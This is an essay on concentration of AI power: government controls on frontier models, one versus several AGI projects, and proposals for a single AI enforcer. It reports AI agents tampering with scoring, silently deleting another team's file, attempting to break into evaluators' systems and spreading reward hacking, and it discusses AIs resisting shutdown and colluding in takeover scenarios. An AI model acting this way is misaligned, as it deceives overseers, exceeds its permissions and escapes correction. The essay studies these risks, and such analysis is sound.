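In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company withheld it from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

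Three days later, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The administration responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not easily separate its foreign users from the rest, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) criticizes both the company and the government, arguing that restricted access puts AI in the hands of a few companies and agencies and takes money and attention away from better defenses, such as faster repair of vulnerable software. The restrictions would also soon lose their purpose. One researcher estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so an open equivalent of Mythos would arrive within about a year.

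A few months can be valuable, though, if defenders use them to fix the flaws the model has found. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. Its objection is stronger against permanent gatekeeping, and Fable's release showed an example of what a gatekeeper can do without users knowing. Anthropic told users when it passed a request to the weaker model, except for distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. AI researchers protested, and within two days the company apologized and made this safeguard visible too. The protest worked because Anthropic had competitors, customers and a reputation to lose.

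The export controls also hurt some of the people who were using Mythos for defense. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that access was cut for parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic eavesdropping agency. In August, after the administration had lifted the restrictions, Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was using the technology to test the protection of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones. Other countries also learned that Washington could cut them off at will. Stimson Center expects some of them to turn to Chinese models, which would limit American control but also the reach of any safeguards that came with it.

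### Licensing without a licensing law

The administration had promised not to license AI. Its executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework under which the government could examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued at the time that the administration had no legal power to impose such a requirement and that courts would immediately block an attempt.

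The export controls came ten days after the order. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not think this process should become the long-term default. The administration approved the wider release on July 8. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, adds that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC, however, that the White House does not approve releases.

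Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a license. OpenAI formally agreed to the limit, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary licensing regime.

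There were real security reasons for some control. Mythos had shown that AI could carry out attacks that existing defenses might not stop, and someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic itself holds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

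The same action could also have been a reprisal. Anthropic had tried to limit how the military used its Claude models, and the Defense Department had been trying to label the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this feud had more to do with the decision than any fear of the model, and calls the result arbitrary. The government had published no test that a model must pass, so nobody outside the government could check which explanation was right. A defense authority that works in secret would create this problem even if it always acted in good faith.

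Such a gatekeeper can ask for more than safety. The James Madison Institute points out that a company earns nothing from a new model until the government approves it, so officials can demand concessions. Early demands may serve the public, but later ones may restrict what a model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives only one political party the latest model before an election, but cites no evidence that this has happened.

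A formal licensing law might have been easier to restrain than this informal system. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that export rules were a poor fit for what the government did, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. A company could use that argument in court against a formal order, but it has much less to challenge if it complies with an official's request. A law could also require the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes the June order for the opposite fault of ruling out mandatory review while creating the benchmark such a review would need.

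In about six weeks, and with no new law, the administration went from disclaiming any licensing power to deciding who could use new models. It was responding to a danger that most of its critics accept was real. This supports the early part of the argument about defensive mandates, in which control grows faster than the rules that govern it. The later part has not been tested. The companies still hold the weights, GPT-5.6 reached the public twelve days after its preview, and senators have demanded information about the framework. The government did not build the models, and it cannot stop Chinese developers from building others.

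### Who may look for weaknesses in encryption

The NSA's intervention in cryptography research goes further, because it concerns what the laboratories may discover as well as what they may sell. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had reported them to the government.

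According to the Reuters story in Geo News, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether all of them did, and the joint statement mentions no pause. The NSA is also considering wider restrictions, though it is not known whether these would be binding:

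- People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking results first.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.

The reasons for caution are strong. Banks, hospitals and armies rely on encryption, and nobody can replace it everywhere in a few weeks. VandeHei reports that the laboratories have not broken it but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work from companies that are responsible for their own security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide how such research proceeds.

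Critics doubt that the restrictions would work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In the 1990s, the United States tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption and failed. According to one of Reuters' sources, the pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, which is most of the estimated 90-day lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to repair them, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

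A first look at every result would also give the NSA something close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. The agency both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. If it learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could warn the public or keep it secret for its own use, and outsiders couldn't tell which it had done. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

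So far, the NSA has warned the public. On December 2 it urged organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that is designed to withstand quantum computers and is not affected by the reported weaknesses. The warning came sooner than the companies expected, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Unlike the danger from misaligned AI, this danger should shrink as more organizations switch, and so should the case for special control over the research. If the restrictions remain after most of the world has changed its encryption, they will no longer serve their original purpose.

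## Whether one AI project is safer than several

The American restrictions of 2026 left AI developers as separate companies, but other proposals would go further. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a program might run alongside the private laboratories or absorb them.

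In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), a self-described rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if one project absorbed the West's other AGI projects. They count development as centralized if only one Western project, in practice an American one, does pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. A regulator that approved each company's training runs would not meet this definition, because it would centralize the enforcement of rules but leave development divided among companies.

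### What would change

Merging Western laboratories into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the race without a merger. In Gan's model, a common rule removed most of the danger while the three labs stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would remove these incentives.

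Merging American AI projects could either lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Hadshar and Davidson note that pooled compute could lengthen it, leaving more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off American chip supplies. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less innovative. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, a pause might be politically harder even with a longer lead.

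Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think American talk of a race could push it into one. A national project announced as a way to beat China would make that more likely.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and better access to the government's security experts, so its model weights should be harder to steal. But the weights would also be a more tempting target, and China might try to steal them sooner, before the defenses were ready. A very large project could also be more exposed to leaks than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each becoming one project with 1,000, any of whom might leak secrets. They think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from less capable thieves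 than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

A single project would concentrate power more than several would, though it is unclear by how much. It would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would be under less pressure to sell its best AI widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker systems. It would also be more closely tied to the US government, which would make a coup easier. The government could limit the concentration of power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying. But a single project would sell good products only as long as government policy made it do so, whereas competing companies have to sell them to survive.

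### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad overall, because it would concentrate power. They also expect little benefit from it. Centralizing would reduce racing within the US, but China would probably speed up, which would offset that gain. The US government could also regulate several projects and help them protect their model weights without merging them.

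The paper lists several ways its case for multiple projects could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow the domestic race, or only a single project might be secure enough. China might lack the compute to respond. Someone might also design a single project that reliably shared its AI and resisted a coup, although the paper found no convincing plan for one.

They do not accept that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but a second could still enter if revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, because each project could then cover its costs with half the revenue. The government could keep the leading project from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

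Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A relatively safe single project might do only pre-training and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. A relatively safe group of projects might need a central body's approval before training much more capable AI.

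### More gambles, or more chances to succeed

Hadshar and Davidson's preference for several projects depends on a low estimate of the risk of AI takeover. They put the risk from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, and say they have not modeled how it compares with the risk from concentrated power. Someone who thinks takeover is much more likely could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project, if having only one made takeover less likely.

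In the forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a critic argues that a single project would be safer, because each extra project adds another chance of building a misaligned system. The critic thinks a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. If one project built an aligned AI and another built a misaligned one three months later, the head start would not help much.

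Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She worried more about a misaligned AI with no equal than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson added that one good project might save the rest by sharing a method of alignment, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or showing that safe development can be profitable. The critic gave these achievements a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors.

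Suppose that five projects each have an independent 40% chance of building an aligned system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.4^5, or about 1%. Five projects are therefore much safer than one with the same 40% chance if a single aligned system is enough to protect everyone, but much more dangerous if a single misaligned system is enough to destroy everyone. Davidson expects the first condition to hold for the next few years but thinks the second could replace it once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

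Governments may share safety methods more readily than companies do. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share a solution to the alignment problem. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Later in the discussion, the critic pointed out that companies had released models that plainly lied and that customers, including the critic, had used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for relying on competition, but only a little, because he did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better. He had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

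### Security, speed and competence

Another objection in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. A commenter supposes that a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, but a 33% chance of stealing them from each of three projects, because the thief's effort is divided. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67^3, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of theft from each would have to fall to about 21%.

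The authors answer that each project only needs to be secure enough, even if a single one would be more secure. They expect the US government to be able to give two to five projects very strong protection. Another commenter points out that a merged project may attract more thieves simply because it is more advanced. At any given level of capability, the commenter expects thieves to be equally interested and the merged project to be better protected. The authors disagree that thieves would be equally interested, because they think the merger itself would convince China that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate, whatever the project had achieved so far.

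One commenter thinks the most important effect of a merger would be to slow progress dramatically, as happened in nuclear fusion, where researchers tried many designs in the 1960s but progress almost stopped after funding went mostly to one type of large reactor. Others reply that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so it is weak evidence about AI. Hadshar and Davidson had counted bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it could reduce the lead over China. They granted that delay could also give researchers more time to solve alignment, but did not favor slowing everything down through incompetence.

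The safety of a single project also depends heavily on who runs it. A careful director could pause the whole Western effort, but under a careless one there would be no safer competitor. One commenter feared that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. This is a serious objection to a merger under a careless government, but several projects might not be safe under that government either, since it would have to regulate them. Hadshar and Davidson expect good versions of both arrangements to depend on the government's competence.

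The domestic debate leaves out the international race, which no government can regulate alone. In the discussion, the authors thought the case for combining the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, but they considered a US-Chinese agreement very unlikely. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, most of the expected gains likewise come from an international monopoly that also keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

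### Weighing takeover against rule by a few

A simple calculation shows how the two dangers trade off. Let *t* be the chance of AI takeover, and let *c* be the chance that a few people gain lasting rule if AI does not take over. Let *w* be how bad that rule would be compared with takeover, so that 0 means harmless and 1 means equally bad. If takeover counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is

*t* + (1 − *t*)*cw*.

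Suppose, for illustration, that several projects have a *t* of 0.20 and a *c* of 0.10, while a single project lowers *t* to 0.15 but raises *c* to 0.25. The expected loss is then 0.20 + 0.08*w* with several projects and 0.15 + 0.2125*w* with one. The two are equal when *w* is 0.05 / 0.1325, or about 0.38. Several projects are therefore better if lasting rule by a few is more than about 38% as bad as AI takeover, and one project is better below that threshold.

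The next table changes some of these illustrative numbers.

| Case | Several projects | One project | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | *t* = 0.20, *c* = 0.10 | *t* = 0.15, *c* = 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Takeover is unlikely | *t* = 0.08, *c* = 0.10 | *t* = 0.06, *c* = 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Takeover is more likely | *t* = 0.35, *c* = 0.10 | *t* = 0.26, *c* = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Merging barely reduces takeover risk | *t* = 0.20, *c* = 0.10 | *t* = 0.18, *c* = 0.25 | 0.16 |
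| Merging increases takeover risk | *t* = 0.20, *c* = 0.10 | *t* = 0.22, *c* = 0.25 | None: several are always better |
| Strong checks on the single project | *t* = 0.20, *c* = 0.10 | *t* = 0.15, *c* = 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Power concentrates even without a merger | *t* = 0.20, *c* = 0.20 | *t* = 0.15, *c* = 0.25 | 0.95 |

In the second and third cases, merging reduces the risk of takeover by about a quarter, as in the original example. The break-even point still moves from 0.14 to 0.75, because cutting a large risk by a quarter removes more risk than cutting a small one by a quarter. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the low estimate of takeover risk. Effective checks on a single project can matter just as much. If they held *c* to 0.15, one project would be better unless rule by a few was even worse than takeover.

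The last case is a real possibility, since a few companies could become very powerful without any merger. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, and almost 70% of them expected the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. Three quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. These forecasts suggest that *c* would not be negligible with several projects, although such power is far from lasting rule by a few.

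People also disagree about *w*. The essay on offense-dominant weapons implies a low value, since it predicted that a few rulers would provide for everyone. Hadshar and Davidson imply a higher one, since they think concentrated power could cost humanity much of the value of its future. The value of *w* also depends on how deadly AI takeover would be, because a harsh and permanent dictatorship comes closer to being equally bad if takeover would kill fewer people. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one participant puts the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and carry around a 25% chance of extinction.

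The formula leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues describe it as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. They doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over a technology its leaders regard as science fiction, but think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the original example with *w* at 0.2, one project has an expected loss of about 0.193, against 0.216 for several. The single project would lose that advantage if the merger added 2.4 percentage points to the chance of a war as bad as AI takeover. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, which would raise *c*.

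### How experts rank the two dangers

Recent surveys suggest that many experts take concentrated power about as seriously as misalignment. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts could see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, both if governments and companies carried on as usual and if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

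| Risk | Carrying on as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The small gap between power centralization and misalignment means little, because the 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from about 12% to 25%, and different people rated each risk, since experts estimated only the risks they said they knew about. The large drop for competitive dynamics fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that regulation could control much of the racing between companies. But Saeri and colleagues caution that larger risks may have fallen more just because they started higher.

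These percentages can't be used as *t* and *c*. Power centralization included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it was much broader than lasting rule by a few. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The scale put authoritarian lock-in and a threat to humanity's existence at the same top level, so it gives no estimate of *w* either. The participants specialized in AI risk and may worry about it more than other experts do.

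People who work on catastrophic AI risk seem to think their field has neglected the danger of people using AI to seize power. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Forty-three of them wanted the field to do more or much more work on AI-enabled takeover by humans. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average answer was 0.78 for that risk and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward less.

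These answers are about where extra effort would help most, so a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greater danger but think it is already better addressed. A critic in the comments says the organizers chose people with similar views and gave them essays that promoted work on human takeover. One of the organizers replies that many of those essays were prominent because attendees had voted for them, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

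AI researchers as a whole may worry less about either outcome. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggest that existential threats are not their main concern. But people tend to answer an open question like this with whatever they think of first, so a researcher who named a more immediate harm might still give takeover a substantial probability.

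## Letting one AI system defend everyone

People would still run a merged AI project, and some of them could refuse an order or talk to the press. The most complete form of centralization would instead make an AI system everyone's defender. This idea has three well-known versions: a guardian that watches over the world for two centuries, a system that shuts down all its rivals in one operation, and a machine that two superpowers build to enforce a treaty between them.

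### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines an AI with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would permanently prevent the more powerful AI from being built.

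The designers would instruct the Nanny only once, by building in its goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing these goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would also have to:

- prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance
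- stay open to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Nobody could order the Nanny to stop. People could try to persuade it, but the Nanny would decide which critics were thoughtful and what the majority would oppose. Goertzel calls it mildly superhuman, yet he compares its lead over humans to our lead over apes, so people could hardly check its reasoning.

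He argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that human regulators are too slow to stop them. He also argues that a permanent ban would be undesirable, and that a Nanny should be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it improves itself. This last premise is the most doubtful. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

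Goertzel expected the first AGI to have explicit goals that its designers could write. He conceded that the problem might be more serious if they had only a weak understanding of how the system worked. Today's leading models are closer to that case, because developers train them and cannot simply write in their goals. This makes Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection stronger now than in 2012.

### The pivotal act

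A pivotal act is a single, world-changing act that moves humanity off a dangerous path. In the most debated version, the first team to build an aligned AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project. The AGI might hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, run media campaigns against them, or threaten them until they give up.

The team would give the order, and only the team could stop the system, if the system still obeyed. Competitors and governments would have no say and might get no warning. Unlike the Nanny, the system could stop afterwards, but then someone else would have to prevent new projects from starting.

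In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets other projects continue. But he denies that the first team to build AGI should therefore attack the other projects. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who will then help regulate the technology.

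He also argues that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. The team has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions stop cooperating with it. As the team grows, its members begin to distrust each other. Staff who leave take the plan with them, and competitors who hear of it fear for their physical safety and race harder. If the team gets a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

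In Gan's model of racing labs, each lab would be less willing to slow down if it feared that the winner would destroy it. The prize's share of everything at stake might then rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and a month's delay would have to lower the accumulated hazard by about 14.3% to be worthwhile, up from 8.3%.

Critch wants humanity to be able to disable runaway AI in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic weapons that destroy hardware, but he objects to AGI developers preparing such measures. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes spreading the change over many acts by many people and institutions, which is harder to coordinate but involves less extreme risks.

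Readers of the first essay replied that it was too optimistic about outsiders. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that advocates of pivotal acts doubt anyone could persuade the United Nations or similar bodies to act, which is not a fallacy. Another wrote that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, but that any realistic strategy needs some of both. A third asked why the other projects had to close, since a safe leading project could supply vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach agreements. That reader later admitted that a careful leader might lose its lead to less cautious projects.

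Washington's reactions to Fable and to the encryption findings partly support Critch, because they show that demonstrations can prompt a government to act. But Washington chose national controls that it barely explained, which is far from the broad, consensual regulation Critch hoped for.

### Consensus-1

In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty between the two countries. The countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Enforcing the treaty takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain the system, so neither government can change its instructions after both approve them.

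A government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat its own computers. If it had replaced 30% of its chips, it would be fighting the replacements as well as everything the other country had. Each side could hide a few data centers, but Consensus-1 would search for them. A commenter on a follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes Consensus-1 as ruling the Earth and using robotic police to keep everyone, including other AIs, to their share of resources.

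The scenario has two endings, and the treaty turns out badly for at least one side in both. In one, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. Consensus-1 inherits their goals, wins people's trust and then kills nearly everyone. In the other, only the Chinese AI is misaligned. It secretly agrees to help the American AI in exchange for a share of space, and the public treaty's enforcement mechanism also enforces this deal. China's leaders do not learn of the deal, and a coup planned by the AIs later removes them from power. The AI Futures Project presents both endings as forecasts, not recommendations.

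*Treaty-Following AI*, a more modest legal proposal, suggests building AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a treaty. Each state would keep its own agents, so no single system would rule. But each state would need some way to know that other states' agents were refusing instructions that breached the treaty.

### An enforcer without ambition

An AI enforcer would be fast and impossible to bribe, and it could apply the same rule to the United States and China. Goertzel argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology and need not apply to other minds. If he is right, states that would never trust each other with such power might trust an AI with it.

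However, a system can resist correction without any personal ambition, because it will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off. Goertzel answers that arguments about AI seeking power mostly concern systems competing with roughly equal rivals, and the Nanny would have none. But one of the Nanny's goals is to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job, and a reliable off switch would be such a technology.

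### Errors that nobody can correct

Goertzel considers the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after the AI Nanny takes over, when it is too late to undo the mistake, but his only response is "Oops."

The length of the Nanny's term makes this a serious problem. If it has a 0.1% chance each year of disastrously misreading its goals, the chance of disaster over 200 years is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. At 1% a year, it is about 87%. To keep the total below 1%, the yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 20,000. The risk might be highest at the start and fall later, but a single early error would still lead to disaster because no other system would be strong enough to contain the Nanny.

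An override would let humans correct the enforcer, but whoever held it would control the enforcer and, through it, everyone else. Goertzel suggests that the developers would be afraid to install a secret override, since people who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. His better suggestion is an open, international and democratic development process. An off switch would be less useful to a would-be dictator than an override that could redirect the enforcer, but it would still help anyone planning an attack, including a misaligned AI that the enforcer was holding back.

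Without an override, the political struggle would shift to the writing of the AI's goals. People who lost that struggle might have to live with the result for centuries, rather than trying again at the next election. States would have good reason to block the project or to finish their own version first. Even apparently neutral goals would favor someone. The Nanny's rule about majorities, for example, would let it do things that a narrow majority opposed. In AI 2027, a committee of officials and executives discusses whether its AI should balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoids answering.

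### How reliable current models are

Many researchers think today's models behave well on the whole. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger considers most of them pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He adapted the piece for the public from an internal Anthropic document.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures one kind of reliability by reporting how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a task, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting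 it.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top are uncertain. As Faisal notes, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

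Even the lowest rate would be high for a world enforcer. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks, and an enforcer would make far more than 100 decisions. Scenarios written to detect cheating may encourage it more than ordinary work does, so the real rate could be lower. But an enforcer's errors could do much more harm than deleting a file.

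*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looked at harder tasks and found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that training matters more than capability. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

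In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to break into AISI's testing systems. An enforcer could easily face an impossible task too, because nobody can be completely certain that no secret AI project exists anywhere. A system ordered to make certain might search and destroy far more than its designers intended.

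The enforcer would probably run as many copies. Using some copies to check others may not be enough, because copies that have seen a bad copy's work may also misbehave, even after the bad copy is caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating spreads between agents that share their work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

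Good test results may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model during training aimed only at capability. As training went on, the model increasingly followed what it believed the grader preferred over what another authority wanted. An enforcer that nobody could override would have no grader with power over it, and no test can safely reproduce that situation.

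*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more important ones. That seems right, and it would rule out most of the models in the table. Good behavior in a small test is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted with more important tasks, because the test doesn't give it a chance to take over the world.

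### Good character and democratic control

Even if developers solved all of this and built an enforcer with excellent values, computer scientist Boaz Barak would still object. Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but he argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that a model's personality, however good, "is never a substitute for our democratic process." He thinks no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself.

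Barak is responding partly to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among humans. Barak thinks such an AI would be much like a benevolent dictator. He credits the success of the United States to checks and balances rather than to its presidents, who have not all been saints or geniuses. He also notes that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedom. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, for example, but Americans later judged that the response had gone too far.

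This objection applies most clearly to the Nanny. Goertzel admits that the Nanny is odious and says the same of government, but voters can replace a government. The objection applies less to a system with one narrow task, such as shutting down unauthorized training runs, though someone would still have to decide which runs were unauthorized.

Barak does not explain how checks and balances would stop an attack that takes minutes, and a country can recover from McCarthyism but not from extinction. His argument would be hard to maintain if only a single unchecked system could prevent such an attack. But nobody has shown this, and several defensive AIs that checked one another might respond almost as quickly.

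## Deciding which defense tasks to centralize

A merged AI project or an AI enforcer would put several defense tasks under the same control. But detecting threats, directing the response, building defensive capability, enforcing rules and developing advanced AI could each go to a different level of authority, just as a town runs its playgrounds while the national government runs the army. Political scientists have studied such divisions since the 1960s, and Americans argued about who should control defense when they adopted their Constitution.

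### Many centers of decision

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren challenged the common view that American metropolitan areas had too many governments. Reformers wanted to merge each area's cities, counties and special districts into a single government. The three men's essay, later a chapter of Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), calls the existing arrangement polycentric, meaning it has many formally independent centers of decision. These centers work as a system only if they take account of one another, through competition, contracts or cooperation, and have some way of settling conflicts.

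The essay gives four criteria for the right scale of a public service:

- **Control:** The responsible body must cover the whole problem. Pasadena had severe smog but could not control it alone, because the polluted air covered a much larger area than the city.
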